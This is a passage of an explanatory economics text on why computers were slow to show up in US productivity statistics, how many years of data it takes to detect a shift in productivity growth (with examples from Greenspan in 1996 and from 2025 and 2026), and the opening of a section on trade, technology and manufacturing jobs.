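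He also thought the mistake had delayed good employment policies by about ten years. When the Council was asking for a $13 billion tax cut, the main federal retraining programme had about $130 million, and the Council did not object to that amount. It could have supported a larger programme without changing its view of what caused unemployment, since the Commission held the same view and still recommended more retraining, help for families who wanted to leave declining areas, a guaranteed minimum income, and public jobs for people whom employers would not hire even in a boom.

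## Why computers did not show up in productivity statistics

In the early 1960s many Americans feared that machines were raising output per worker faster than the economy could create jobs. Twenty-five years later economists worried that productivity was growing too slowly. American companies were spending billions of dollars a year on computers, yet output per worker was growing more slowly than it had before most offices owned one.

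Robert Solow's remark that computers did not show up in the productivity statistics comes from *We'd Better Watch Out*, his July 1987 review of a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. Cohen and Zysman had announced a revolution in factory automation but said they did not need to show a break in productivity growth. Solow replied that they, "like everyone else", were embarrassed because a drastic change in working life had come with slower productivity growth in every country, including Japan. He did not offer a cause for the slowdown.

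Triplett gives the figures behind the remark. American labour productivity grew by 2.9 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973, and by 1.1 per cent a year after that. Output per hour doubles in about 24 years at the first rate and in about 63 years at the second. Total factor productivity growth fell from 1.9 per cent a year to 0.2 per cent.

These numbers raise two questions that economists often treated as one. The first is why growth slowed around 1973, and the second is why computers did not speed it up again. Zvi Griliches, a leading specialist on productivity, thought the slowdown was "a problem, but not a computer problem". Several explanations answered only one of the two questions.

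### Computers were a small part of the economy

The simplest answer comes from growth accounting, which estimates each input's contribution to output growth by multiplying its share of income by its growth rate. If computers earn 1 per cent of national income and companies enlarge their stock of computers by 25 per cent in a year, the extra computers add 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 percentage points to output growth. Companies would have to double the stock every year to add a full point.

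Economists have to estimate computers' share of income because most companies own their computers rather than rent them. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, use the example of a personal computer in 1997. Its owner needed a return of about 4 per cent, as on any other asset. The machine also lost about 30 per cent of its value to depreciation and another 34 per cent because the price of computing power kept falling. A computer worth $1,000 therefore had to earn about $680 that year to be worth owning. Multiplying the value of all computers by such rates and dividing by total income gives their share.

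Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, first made this calculation in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994). According to an article by Jeremy Leonard in World Economic Affairs (1999), they found that computers added 0.09 percentage points a year to output growth of 3.42 per cent in the 1970s, and 0.21 points to growth of 2.27 per cent between 1980 and 1992. Triplett notes that when Oliner and Sichel assumed much higher returns for computers than for other equipment, the contribution was still only 0.3 or 0.4 points. They concluded that expectations had been unrealistic and that there had never been a puzzle.

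*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) supported them by applying the same calculation to earlier technologies. Information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communication equipment, added about 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth between 1974 and 1990. Electricity added 0.56 points a year between 1899 and 1929, and steam, including the railways, added 0.26 points a year in Britain between 1830 and 1860. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which raises the measured contribution of computers, and nobody has done the same for dynamos. Crafts therefore thought computers and electricity had contributed roughly equally. He thought the real paradox was that economists had expected so much so soon.

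This explanation has held up better than the others. By the late 1990s most specialists accepted it as the reason computers had added little up to then. It does not explain the first puzzle, since a small input can hardly account for the collapse of total factor productivity growth after 1973. It also relies on growth accounting, which credits computers with a normal return by assuming that companies buy sensibly, and critics of computers disputed that assumption. The method would have credited a bank's new computers with the same contribution even if the bank had never unpacked them.

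### Were companies wasting their money?

Attewell's *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox* reviews early studies of computers and productivity, including work by the Wall Street economist Stephen Roach. Service companies had bought 84 per cent of the IT in the United States, but by Roach's figures white-collar workers were no more productive in 1987 than in the mid-1960s. Manufacturers, who had bought much less, had done better. Yet Ernst Berndt and Catherine Morrison found that IT investment in twenty manufacturing industries between 1976 and 1986 was associated with lower labour productivity. Paul Strassmann surveyed 292 businesses and found no relation between their IT spending and their productivity.

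There were exceptions, such as Paul Osterman's finding that between 1972 and 1978 an industry with 10 per cent more computing power employed 1.8 per cent fewer clerks for the same output. But most of the evidence available around 1990 suggested that computers were a poor investment.

Better data on individual companies reversed this. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt followed 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Leonard reports that they estimated computer investment raised a firm's productivity two to eight times as much as the same amount of other investment. The gain also grew with time. Their *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth* already shows a positive effect from one year to the next. In the version they published in 2003, the one-year gain was about what a normal investment would earn, and the gain over five to seven years was up to five times as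 large.

A return several times the normal one needs explaining, because companies should keep buying computers until the excess return disappears. Brynjolfsson and Hitt argued that a company that bought computers also had to train people, rewrite procedures and change who made which decisions. The accounts did not record these costs as computer investment, so the measured return on computers was really the return on all of this spending.

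In experiments with word processors in the early 1980s, too, the gain depended on who did which job. Typists who switched from typewriters became much faster. But when managers and other professionals began to compose their own letters on word processors, the letters cost about as much as before, because well-paid people were now typing and revising them.

Well-run companies may both buy more computers and grow faster, and more data of the same kind would not remove this weakness in the firm studies. Tracking each firm over time helps by removing differences between firms that never change, but a company that hires a better manager may improve and buy computers in the same year.

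A firm can also gain at the expense of its rivals. Triplett raises this possibility and cites a stock market study by Timothy Bresnahan, Paul Milgrom and Jonathan Paul, which concluded that better information mostly changed which traders made the money and added nothing to the total. If this were typical, company accounts would show high returns while national productivity stayed flat, as economists saw in the early 1990s. Nobody measured how common it was. National productivity growth rose soon afterwards, which is evidence against this as the main explanation, but it could still apply in trades such as finance and advertising.

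### The dynamo

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, explained the delay by comparing computers with electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. History News Network describes the resulting factories as having several floors stacked around the engine, with all the belts running at the same speed. When owners first bought electric motors, many kept the shafts and belts and used a motor to turn a group of machines. This added equipment without changing how people worked. Later they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory around the flow of work. Devine argues in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) that the energy this saved mattered less than the extra output it allowed from the same workers and equipment.

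Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but American factories took about forty years to get most of their mechanical power from electric motors. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that motors supplied about 5 per cent of that power in 1899 and 11 per cent in 1904, and did not supply more than half until the 1920s. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 0.5 per cent a year between 1899 and 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year over the next decade. Crafts cites an estimate that motors on individual machines accounted for 2.4 percentage points of the 5.3 per cent.

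David thought the United States of the late 1980s was at a stage with computers like the one factories had reached with electricity in about 1900. Computers provided about half of one per cent of the services that American business got from its equipment in 1979, and nearly 14 per cent in 1990. On David's view, Solow had looked for the gains too early.

Triplett disputed the comparison with electricity. The price of computing power had fallen more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, and the price of electricity had not fallen in a similar way. He argued that electricity was at first too expensive to displace a working water wheel, so people used it for new purposes and replaced the old machinery later. Computers were so cheap that they quickly replaced desk calculators and card sorters, and each later use was worth less than the one before. If Triplett was right, the most valuable uses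 had already come and there was no reason to expect a surge in productivity.

David replied that buyers care about the price of useful computing, including software. He cited Sichel's finding that this price fell by 7.9 per cent a year between 1987 and 1993. Electricity prices had fallen by 7 per cent a year between 1899 and 1948. He also said that the speed of the change depended on how hard it was to reorganise work, which the price of the machine does not determine. This second reply is stronger, and the findings on individual firms support it.

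The analogy is also weak on the electrical side, because the effect of factory electrification is hard to isolate. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, acknowledge that the surge of the 1920s coincided with major changes in the American labour market, new methods of management and favourable economic conditions. David also warned that the analogy could not predict when a surge would come or how large it would be, but many people who have repeated the story leave this out.

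### Did the statistics miss the output?

In 1994 Griliches gave what he called a very simple explanation, that more than 70 per cent of private computer investment had gone into trade, finance, property and other services, where output is hard to measure. Banking was an extreme case. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the official figures for bank output followed the number of bank employees, so measured labour productivity in banking could not grow.

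The same article compares industries that used many computers with industries that used few. Between 1960 and 1973, labour productivity in the computer-using manufacturing industries grew by 2.8 per cent a year, slightly less than in other manufacturing industries. Between 1990 and 1996 it grew by 5.7 per cent, against 2.6 per cent in the others. Outside manufacturing, productivity in the two groups grew at almost the same rate, 0.9 and 0.8 per cent. If computers helped offices as much as factories, statisticians were failing to count much of what offices produced.

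Cash machines halved the cost of a transaction, but customers made about twice as many, so Triplett concludes that the banks saved little and the gain was in convenience. He adds that economists who built better measures of bank output did not find that output had grown faster.

Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if the errors also became larger after 1973, since a constant error lowers the growth rate equally in both periods. David tested whether a shift towards sectors that are hard to measure could have had this effect. These sectors produced an average of 49.6 per cent of private output between 1947 and 1969 and 59.7 per cent between 1969 and 1990. Their measured productivity grew about 1.4 points a year more slowly than that of other sectors. A ten-point shift towards them therefore lowers overall measured productivity growth by about 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14 points a year. David's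 own figure is 0.13, which is less than 12 per cent of the slowdown.

David left open one other way that measurement error could have grown. Price statisticians are slow to include new products, whose prices usually fall fastest when they first appear. Triplett had pointed out that the number of products in an average American grocery store quadrupled between 1948 and 1972 but only doubled between 1972 and 1994, so variety was growing more slowly. David answered that the total is the wrong measure, because new products also replace old ones. By his rough estimate, the share of new products in a supermarket's stock rose from 9 per cent in the mid-1970s to 46 per cent in 1992. That would have increased the error, though neither man could say by how much, and some new products, such as a new flavour of breakfast cereal, add little value.

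Griliches was probably right that some of what computers did never reached the statistics, but by 2000 most specialists doubted that this could explain the slowdown. People revived the argument when growth slowed again after 2004, and the Chicago economist Chad Syverson tested it in 2017. He found that the new slowdown was no worse in countries where IT played a larger part. If unmeasured digital output were the cause, it should have been worse there.

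### The acceleration after 1995

Labour productivity in American business outside farming grew by 1.61 per cent a year between 1991 and 1995 and by 2.66 per cent between 1996 and 1999. Oliner and Sichel repeated the calculation that had once made computers look unimportant, and this time they found a large role for them. Companies were increasing their stock of hardware by 36 per cent a year, twice the earlier rate, and hardware's share of income had risen from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. Hardware alone now added 0.62 percentage points a year to output growth, up from 0.24.

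They divided the speed-up in labour productivity as follows.

| Source of the speed-up, 1991–95 to 1996–99 | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More IT equipment and software per hour worked | 0.46 |
| Faster TFP growth in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| Faster TFP growth in making other chips | 0.11 |
| Faster TFP growth in the rest of business | 0.32 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour worked | 0.04 |
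| Slower improvement in workers' skills | −0.13 |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | 1.05 |

The first two rows add up to 0.72 points, about two-thirds of the total. Oliner and Sichel worked out the second row from prices. If computers become much cheaper while their makers' costs hold steady, the makers must be producing more from the same inputs.

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, the best-known sceptic, agreed that making computers had raised productivity growth but denied that using them had. He estimated that labour productivity in computer manufacturing grew by 25.1 per cent a year before 1995, when the industry produced 0.9 per cent of business output, and by 35.1 per cent a year afterwards, when it produced 1.5 per cent. The industry's extra contribution to productivity growth was therefore (0.015 × 35.1) − (0.009 × 25.1) = 0.3 percentage points. In 1999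 he estimated that the underlying trend in productivity growth had also risen by 0.3 points, which on his figures left no gain from using computers. He attributed most of the remaining speed-up to the boom, because output per worker usually rises when business is brisk.

After the government revised the national accounts in October 1999, Gordon's estimate of the rise in the trend went up to 0.5 points. Gains in computer making did not account for 0.2 of those points. His case weakened further when productivity kept growing quickly through the recession of 2001, because a gain that came from the boom should have ended with it.

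Other economists disagreed with Oliner and Sichel more about amounts than about direction. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated that hardware had added 0.36 percentage points a year between 1996 and 1998, compared with Oliner and Sichel's 0.58. Much of the difference arises because Jorgenson and Stiroh counted the services of people's own homes and cars as output, which makes business computers a smaller share of the total, and assumed that a new computer starts to contribute only after a year. Stiroh then compared industries and found, as Crafts reports, that those using IT most intensively had contributed most of the acceleration. Triplett and Barry Bosworth later found that productivity growth in services had also sped up, so the gains had appeared in the sectors where Griliches thought the statistics were missing them.

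The late-1990s acceleration in productivity fits both the small-share explanation and the delay explanation, because both allowed for a rise once companies owned enough computers. They differ on total factor productivity (TFP). If computers were just cheap ordinary equipment, they should raise labour productivity but not TFP in the industries that bought them. If companies were at last learning to reorganise, TFP should rise too. Crafts reports that TFP growth outside IT production contributed 0.51 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1995 and 1.13 points between 1996 and 2000. That favours David's delay explanation, but some of the increase came from the boom, and Crafts wrote in November 2001 that it was too soon to tell how much.

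### The slowdown after 2004

Rapid growth in American labour productivity lasted about a decade. After about 2004 growth slowed to roughly half that pace, even though companies had far more IT than in 1995.

Gordon was wrong to say that using computers added nothing to productivity, but he was closer than his opponents on how long the gains would last. He later argued that offices and shops had made one great change, from paper to networked computers, and had little left to gain once it was complete. In 2000, Oliner and Sichel expected a sizeable part of the boost to continue for several years, and it did, but it ended not long after that.

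In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues questioned part of IT's earlier success. They separated American manufacturing industries that use IT from those that make it. Without the computer makers, the productivity advantage of IT-intensive industries was much smaller, depended on how IT was measured, and did not grow after the late 1990s. Output in these industries had fallen relative to the rest of manufacturing, and where productivity had risen, it was because employment fell even faster.

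This makes the comparison in *Issues in Science and Technology* look less impressive, because computer makers were heavy users of computers and had exceptionally fast productivity growth for other reasons. It does not overturn the findings for the whole economy, since most computers were in services. Manufacturers were also losing sales to imports in these years, which can shrink an industry regardless of the software it uses.

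### The J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned the delay argument into a formula in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). At a hypothetical delivery firm, 100 workers deliver 100 loads a day. The firm buys route-planning software, and ten workers stop delivering for a year to redesign the routes and train the drivers. The other 90 deliver 90 loads a day, so output per worker appears to fall by a tenth. The ten have produced a valuable new way of working, but statisticians do not count it as output.

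Some years later all 100 workers are back on the road and deliver 120 loads, a fifth more per worker than at the start. Part of that gain, say two loads, is the return on the redesign, just as a van earns a return. Statisticians never counted the redesign as capital, so they credit those two loads to TFP. Measured productivity is too low while the firm invests and too high when the investment earns a return, so its graph dips and then climbs, like a J.

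For a whole economy the relation is roughly:

measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − (unrecorded investment's share of output × its growth) + (unrecorded capital's share of income × its growth)

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure, after correcting for the unmeasured investment that accompanies computers and software.

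Michael Kiley of the Federal Reserve proposed an earlier version of this idea in 1999. He assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's work, and calculated that they had lowered output growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year since the mid-1970s. He expected them to add about half a point once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel objected that the costs of training, support and maintenance continue after a company installs its machines. The J-curve partly addresses this objection by treating the early costs as investment in a lasting asset. But spending to keep old systems running creates no such asset, and company accounts seldom separate the two kinds of spending.

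The main difficulty is that economists cannot observe the hidden investment directly, so they infer it from share prices. If investors value a company with a lot of software far above the cost of its recorded assets, economists treat the excess as the value of its unrecorded ones. But share prices also reflect monopoly profits and hopes that are never realized, and investors were very hopeful at the end of the 1990s. When a company is overpriced, this method mistakes the overpricing for valuable unrecorded assets, such as good procedures.

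The curve is also too easy to fit to events afterwards. An advocate can read slow growth before 1995 as the dip and the next decade as the climb. The advocate must then explain the slowdown after 2004 as a second dip, or concede that the gains had run out, as Gordon believed. To tell these explanations apart in advance, someone would have to say how much hidden investment companies are making and by what year it should pay off.

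## How many years of data reveal a change in productivity growth

Economists now date the American productivity slowdown to about 1973 and the recovery to about 1995, but they agreed on those dates only years later. Part of that delay was unavoidable, because productivity growth varies so much from year to year that even an observer with perfect data has to wait to distinguish a change in the average from ordinary variation. This wait is called the *detection lag*, and a short formula estimates its length.

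### The arithmetic of waiting

The usual test compares average growth since a suspected change with average growth before it:

t = change ÷ (s × √(1/n + 1/m))

The change is the difference between the two averages, n is the number of years since the change, and m is the number of years before it. The yearly noise, s, is the typical distance between one year's growth and the average. The expression after the division sign is the gap that chance alone would typically produce, and it shrinks with more years of data because good and bad years cancel out. Statisticians usually look for a t of about 2, because chance produces a gap at least that large only about one time in twenty.

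Suppose the noise is 1.5 percentage points and there are 20 earlier years to compare with. If growth rises by 1 point, t reaches 2 when √(1/n + 1/20) equals 1 ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.333. Squaring gives 1/n = 0.111 − 0.05 = 0.061, so n is about 16 years. If growth rises by 1.5 points, t reaches 2 after 5 years.

The true noise in yearly productivity growth is probably between 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) puts it at about the size of the shifts of the 1970s and 1990s, which were roughly 1.5 points each. That estimate covers 1948 to 2003, so the shifts themselves inflate it. The paper's yearly growth rates for 1990 to 2003 vary by only about 1.1 points around averages of 1.4 per cent up to 1995 and 2.9 per cent afterwards.

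| Change in average growth | Years needed if noise is 1.1 points | Years needed if noise is 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 2.4 | 5 |
| 1 point | 6.4 | 16 |
| 0.5 points | about 600 | never |

The last row follows from the formula, absurd as it looks, because twenty earlier years give only a rough estimate of the old average, and no amount of later data can improve it. The contribution that Oliner and Sichel estimated for computers in the 1980s was smaller still, so nobody could have detected it by watching the national average.

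The test also flatters the observer, because it assumes that he knows when the change began. Someone who tries every possible starting year will often find an impressive t by luck. Edge and colleagues used a test that allows for this on the figures for 1948 to 2003. Even with half a century of data, chance would have produced as strong a sign of a shift about one time in ten. (Their test looked for a single shift, and the period contained two in opposite directions, which made both harder to find.)

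Quarterly figures are too erratic to reveal a change sooner. Kahn and Rich calculated in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* that quarterly growth, expressed as an annual rate, typically differs from its average by nearly 4 percentage points. It was above 5 per cent or below zero in 43 per cent of quarters between 1947 and 2006. Productivity also tends to fall in recessions and jump early in recoveries, so several good quarters in a row may share a temporary cause.

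### Revisions

Statisticians publish a first estimate within weeks and then revise it for years, so real observers have to work with imperfect data. Anderson and Kliesen (2005), in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*, compared first-published figures with later ones for 1985 to 2005. The average revision to a quarter's growth rate, up or down, was about 1.8 percentage points, as large as the growth rate itself in many periods.

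During 1995 the first figures suggested that productivity was accelerating. By the middle of 1996 statisticians had cut their estimate of growth for 1995 to below 1 per cent, which looked like a slowdown. Edge and colleagues report that the estimate for 1996 was instead revised up, from 0.7 per cent in January 1997 to 1.3 per cent a year later and 2.5 per cent in January 1999. Anderson and Kliesen concluded that the published data did not suggest an acceleration until the third quarter of 1997, and did not clearly support one until mid-1998.

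Statisticians have revised even the growth estimate for 1973, the year used to date the slowdown. The first estimate was about 3 per cent. They later cut it sharply, then began raising it in the late 1980s. By 2005 it was higher than the first estimate, so 1973 no longer looks like a slow year.

Revisions can correct errors or change what counts as output. In late 1999 the government began to treat the software that companies buy as investment, not as a running cost. Changes in method that year added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in 1987–94 but only 0.2 points in 1995–98. They therefore raised estimates of growth in both periods but slightly reduced the estimated acceleration between them.

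### How long the forecasters took

The table below shows the test run on the figures people had at the time, the yearly growth rates that Edge and colleagues collected from each January's publications. The test uses noise of 1.1 points and 22 earlier years. The earlier average is 1.1 per cent, the figure the economist Alan Blinder used in 1997, until the revision of late 1999, and 1.4 per cent after it. The last column is the long-run forecast of the President's Council of Economic Advisers.

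| January | Average growth since 1996, as then published (%) | Earlier average (%) | t | Council's forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1.60 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1999 | 2.00 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2000 | 2.55 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 2001 | 2.86 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The Council raised its forecast sharply in the same year that the t-statistic came close to 2, and other forecasters did much the same. They took a long time to revise their forecasts, but they did so about when the evidence began to support a change.

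Edge and colleagues found that the forecasts fit a simple rule very well: each year the forecaster moves the old estimate about 11.5 per cent of the way towards the latest growth rate. If the estimate is 1.3 per cent and productivity grows by 3 per cent, the new estimate is 1.3 + 0.115 × 1.7 = 1.5 per cent. If growth stays at 3 per cent, the estimate takes about six years to close half the gap. The rule matches the forecasts only when applied to the figures available each January. With the revised figures, the rule gives an estimate that rises smoothly, so the jump in 2000 came largely from revisions to the data.

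The 1970s went similarly. The Council lowered its estimate of trend growth from 2.8 per cent in 1970 to 2.4 in 1974, 2.1 in 1977 and 1.5 in 1979. Edge and colleagues judge that economists took about five years to recognise the size of the slowdown. The formula gives the same figure for a 1.5-point change with noise of 1.5 points. Households and firms may have taken far longer. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016) infers from their spending and investment that they adjusted their expectations only in the 2000s. That estimate depends on a model of the whole economy, and much other research dates the break in productivity growth to the 2000s.

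The delay in recognising the productivity slowdown of the 1970s harmed the economy. A central bank tries to keep spending in line with what the economy can produce. Suppose the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year and productivity by 1.5 per cent, but the bank still assumes productivity is growing by 2.8 per cent. It expects output to grow by 3.8 per cent when only 2.5 per cent is possible. After four years it sees about 5 per cent of spare capacity that doesn't exist, and keeps interest rates low to use it. Kahn and Rich report a widespread belief that this mistake contributed to the double-digit inflation that followed. Policymakers had also never seen inflation and unemployment rise together on such a scale, which made the cause harder to find.

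Slow recognition is not always harmful. In Edge and colleagues' model, when people immediately recognise a lasting rise in productivity growth, they demand higher returns, and investment and employment drop. When people at first mistake the rise for a temporary one, the result is a long boom, much like that of the late 1990s.

### Greenspan in 1996

Alan Greenspan, chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, recognized that productivity growth had accelerated before the statistics showed it. In August 1996 unemployment was 5.1 per cent, the lowest in seven years, and several of his colleagues wanted to raise interest rates before wages and prices rose sharply. Tran (1996), in *How the Fed helped the US*, described Greenspan as resisting them. Greenspan thought productivity was growing faster than the official figures implied, so companies could raise wages without raising prices.

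Anderson and Kliesen (2010), in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)*, used transcripts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee to trace why Alan Greenspan believed productivity was rising. His first evidence was that orders for high-tech equipment had picked up in 1993 although the economy was sluggish, which suggested that plant managers expected high returns. Orders and profits kept rising through 1994 and 1995. In December 1995 he told the committee that the productivity gains were hard to find mainly because "the data are lousy".

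He also inferred productivity from costs. The labour cost of each unit of output is hourly pay divided by output per hour. If hourly pay rises 3.5 per cent and labour cost per unit rises 0.5 per cent, output per hour must have risen about 3 per cent. In the mid-1990s, hourly pay and profit margins were both rising while prices were not rising much, which is hard to explain unless workers were producing more per hour.

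In 1996 two Federal Reserve economists, Lawrence Slifman and Carol Corrado, examined the official productivity data for the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan. *Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs* began from published figures for productivity growth since 1973, which were about 1.25 per cent a year in all private business and 1.75 per cent in nonfinancial corporations, about two-thirds of the total. Those figures implied growth of only about 0.25 per cent a year in the remaining third. Within that third, the data showed productivity in unincorporated service firms falling by about half a per cent a year for two decades, which Slifman and Corrado thought unlikely.

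Their study supported his distrust of the data but not his belief in an acceleration, because a constant error is not evidence of a change in growth. Anderson and Kliesen note that the study found no acceleration in the data. The American Prospect adds that if the statistics understated productivity, they understated output too, so the real dispute was how far unemployment could fall without raising inflation. This is a good objection to the popular story but a weaker one to the argument from costs, because productivity that grows faster than pay holds prices down for a while at any level of unemployment.

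Greenspan was right that productivity growth had picked up in 1996. It now appears to have been around 2.5 per cent that year, and inflation kept falling while unemployment dropped below 4 per cent by 2000. But he had been making the same argument since December 1992. In March 1993 he told the committee that the pickup in productivity was substantial and "basically real", yet figures published in 2004 put productivity growth at 0.5 per cent in 1993 and 0.6 per cent in 1995. Because he had made the argument for years before it was correct, his being right in 1996 is weak evidence that he could recognize an acceleration.

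Committee members had also used similar evidence before and been wrong. In 1983 and 1984 Frank Morris, president of the Boston Federal Reserve, argued from companies' reports and their spending on electronics that the staff's estimate of productivity growth, about 1 per cent, was much too low. Growth in the 1980s turned out to be 1.4 per cent a year, close to the staff's figure. In 1992 the staff cited this episode as a reason to doubt Greenspan.

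Greenspan's method was still better than waiting for the productivity figures. Kahn and Rich built a statistical model that combines productivity with workers' pay and consumer spending, which should share a trend in the long run. Using only the data available at the time, it would have detected the 1990s shift within two years, by 1998 or 1999. In September 1999, four years into the acceleration, Plosser (1999) still gave three reasons for caution, including the narrow range of industries that had gained. Greenspan therefore showed skill in using pay and profits, though his timing was partly luck. He acknowledged the uncertainty in 1995, when he said that nobody would be sure for "probably five to ten years".

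Data revisions can easily mislead such methods. For about a year from mid-2005, the same model showed signs of a return to slow growth. The signs disappeared when statisticians revised pay upwards, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich reported that the trend remained strong. The earlier signs were probably correct. Marginal Revolution's *Where did the productivity slowdown come from?* (2014) quotes the economist John Fernald's later finding that growth had already slowed before the recession that began in 2007, probably returning close to its 1973–95 pace.

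### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

American productivity is growing quickly again, and some people credit artificial intelligence. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the first official estimate for July to September, an annual growth rate of 3.6 per cent. Mutikani's *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised this to 4.9 per cent on 8 December. Productivity in that quarter was 2.4 per cent higher than a year earlier.

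A rate of 4.9 per cent is 2.5 points above 2.4, well within the usual quarterly noise of nearly 4 points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) also reported 4.9 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, and The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked that jump to heavy business investment in AI. The Bureau first published 2.8 per cent for the next quarter and then cut it to 1.8, as Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reported.

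Yearly figures are a fairer test. CME Group gives productivity growth of 2.0 per cent in 2023, 3.0 in 2024 and 2.2 in 2025. The average is 2.4 per cent if the latest figure, also 2.4, counts as a fourth year. Employ America's *Dream of the 90s* (2024) puts the average for the 2010s at 1.1 per cent, so growth has risen by 1.3 points. If the yearly noise has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, t = 1.3 ÷ (1.1 × √(1/4 + 1/10)) = 2.0. If it is 1.5 points, t falls to 1.5.

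This is respectable evidence of faster growth, but it depends on the choice of years. Employ America reports that productivity fell by 2 per cent in 2022, and starting the count in that year lowers average growth to about 1.5 per cent and t to 0.7. The 2010s were also an unusually slow decade. Growth since 2023 is ordinary compared with the 2.3 per cent average that Kahn and Rich give for the first sixty years after the Second World War.

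The evidence that AI caused the acceleration is much weaker than the evidence that productivity growth sped up. Growth in the latest year was the same as the average for 2023 to 2025, although AI systems improved enormously over that period. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, and Employ America argued a year later that the causes of the 2023 rebound were more like those of the 1990s boom than the arrival of AI. If AI did contribute later, it must have offset a decline in other sources of growth, because the overall rate did not rise.

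AI investment also raises output without making workers more productive, because building a data centre itself counts as output. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. The boom may also be raising output per hour temporarily, as Gordon argued about the late 1990s. Mutikani suggests that the causation runs the other way, and that higher productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month. Both explanations fit the same figures, since output per hour rises whenever output grows faster than hours.

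The cost evidence Greenspan relied on is less encouraging now than it was in the late 1990s. In 1998 pay per hour at nonfinancial corporations rose by 4.0 per cent, but labour cost per unit of output rose by only 0.2 per cent. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, labour cost per unit across nonfarm business rose by 1.8 per cent. The comparison is rough because the second figure covers more kinds of business. The Federal Reserve was also preparing to raise interest rates, which Greenspan resisted doing in 1996.

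An investor quoted by The Overshoot calculated that the share prices of the main AI companies imply an extra 1.5 points of productivity growth a year for the next five to ten years. If an acceleration of that size began in 2026, the formula suggests that yearly figures would reveal it between early 2029 and early 2031, before allowing for revisions. If AI adds half a point a year, which would still be a large effect for one technology, the national average may never show it.

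## Trade or technology? American manufacturing jobs and the China shock

American manufacturing employment fell by 3.4 million, or 20 per cent, between 2000 and 2007, and the recession that followed destroyed many more jobs. Many economists blamed automation because measured output per factory worker was growing fast. Many factory workers and some politicians blamed imports, above all from China. The economists had formed their view in the 1990s, during an argument about wages, when Americans still bought little from China.

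### The case for technology in the 1990s

In 1992 the presidential candidate Ross Perot predicted that free trade with Mexico would make a "giant sucking sound" as jobs moved south. Many Americans were ready to believe him. Lawrence and Slaughter reported in *International Trade and American Wages in the 1980s* (1993) that average hourly earnings, in 1982 prices, had fallen from $8.55 in 1973 to $7.43 in 1992. According to *Trade, Jobs, and Wages* (Krugman and Lawrence, 1993), opinion leaders broadly agreed that trade deficits and cheap imports were to blame. Krugman and Lawrence thought this might be slightly true, but that each effect was "quantitatively minor".

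Lawrence and Slaughter found that average pay, when divided by the prices of what American businesses produced, had grown about as fast as output per hour. They argued that pay bought less mainly because productivity was growing slowly and consumer prices had risen faster than the prices of other goods, such as machinery. The Congressional Research Service (1994) gave Congress much the same explanation and concluded that wages would have done badly "with or without trade". Sachs (1994) thought trade had done more to widen the gap between high and low pay, but agreed about average wages.

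It was harder to explain why less-educated workers had fallen so far behind. Textbook theory predicts this when a rich country buys more from poor ones, because the goods that unskilled workers make become cheaper and employers want fewer such workers. The theory also predicts that factories will use more unskilled labour for each skilled worker, because unskilled labour has become relatively cheap. Lawrence and Slaughter found no fall in the relative prices of such goods in the 1980s. Sachs found that prices had moved in the predicted direction, but not dramatically. Factories were hiring more skilled workers despite their higher wages, which suggests that new technology had made them more useful.

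Lawrence, in *Trade, Multinationals & Labor*, found the same shift towards skilled workers in the home plants of American multinationals and in their foreign ones. He took this as a sign that shared technology was the cause, since moving unskilled work abroad should have shifted the foreign plants towards unskilled workers. Economists later realised that moving work abroad could also produce this pattern, because a task that counts as unskilled in Ohio may count as skilled in Mexico, and moving it then raises the average skill of the work in both places.

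Imports from poor countries were also too small to explain much, and trade had grown fastest in the 1970s, before the pay gap widened. The share of Americans working in factories had been shrinking since 1944, when it was 39 per cent. According to *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016), a review of the debate, most specialists believed by about 2000 that trade had contributed little to the loss of factory jobs or to inequality. They also believed that workers who lost their jobs to imports could readily move to other regions, and that any harm would fall on low-skilled workers across the country, not on particular towns.

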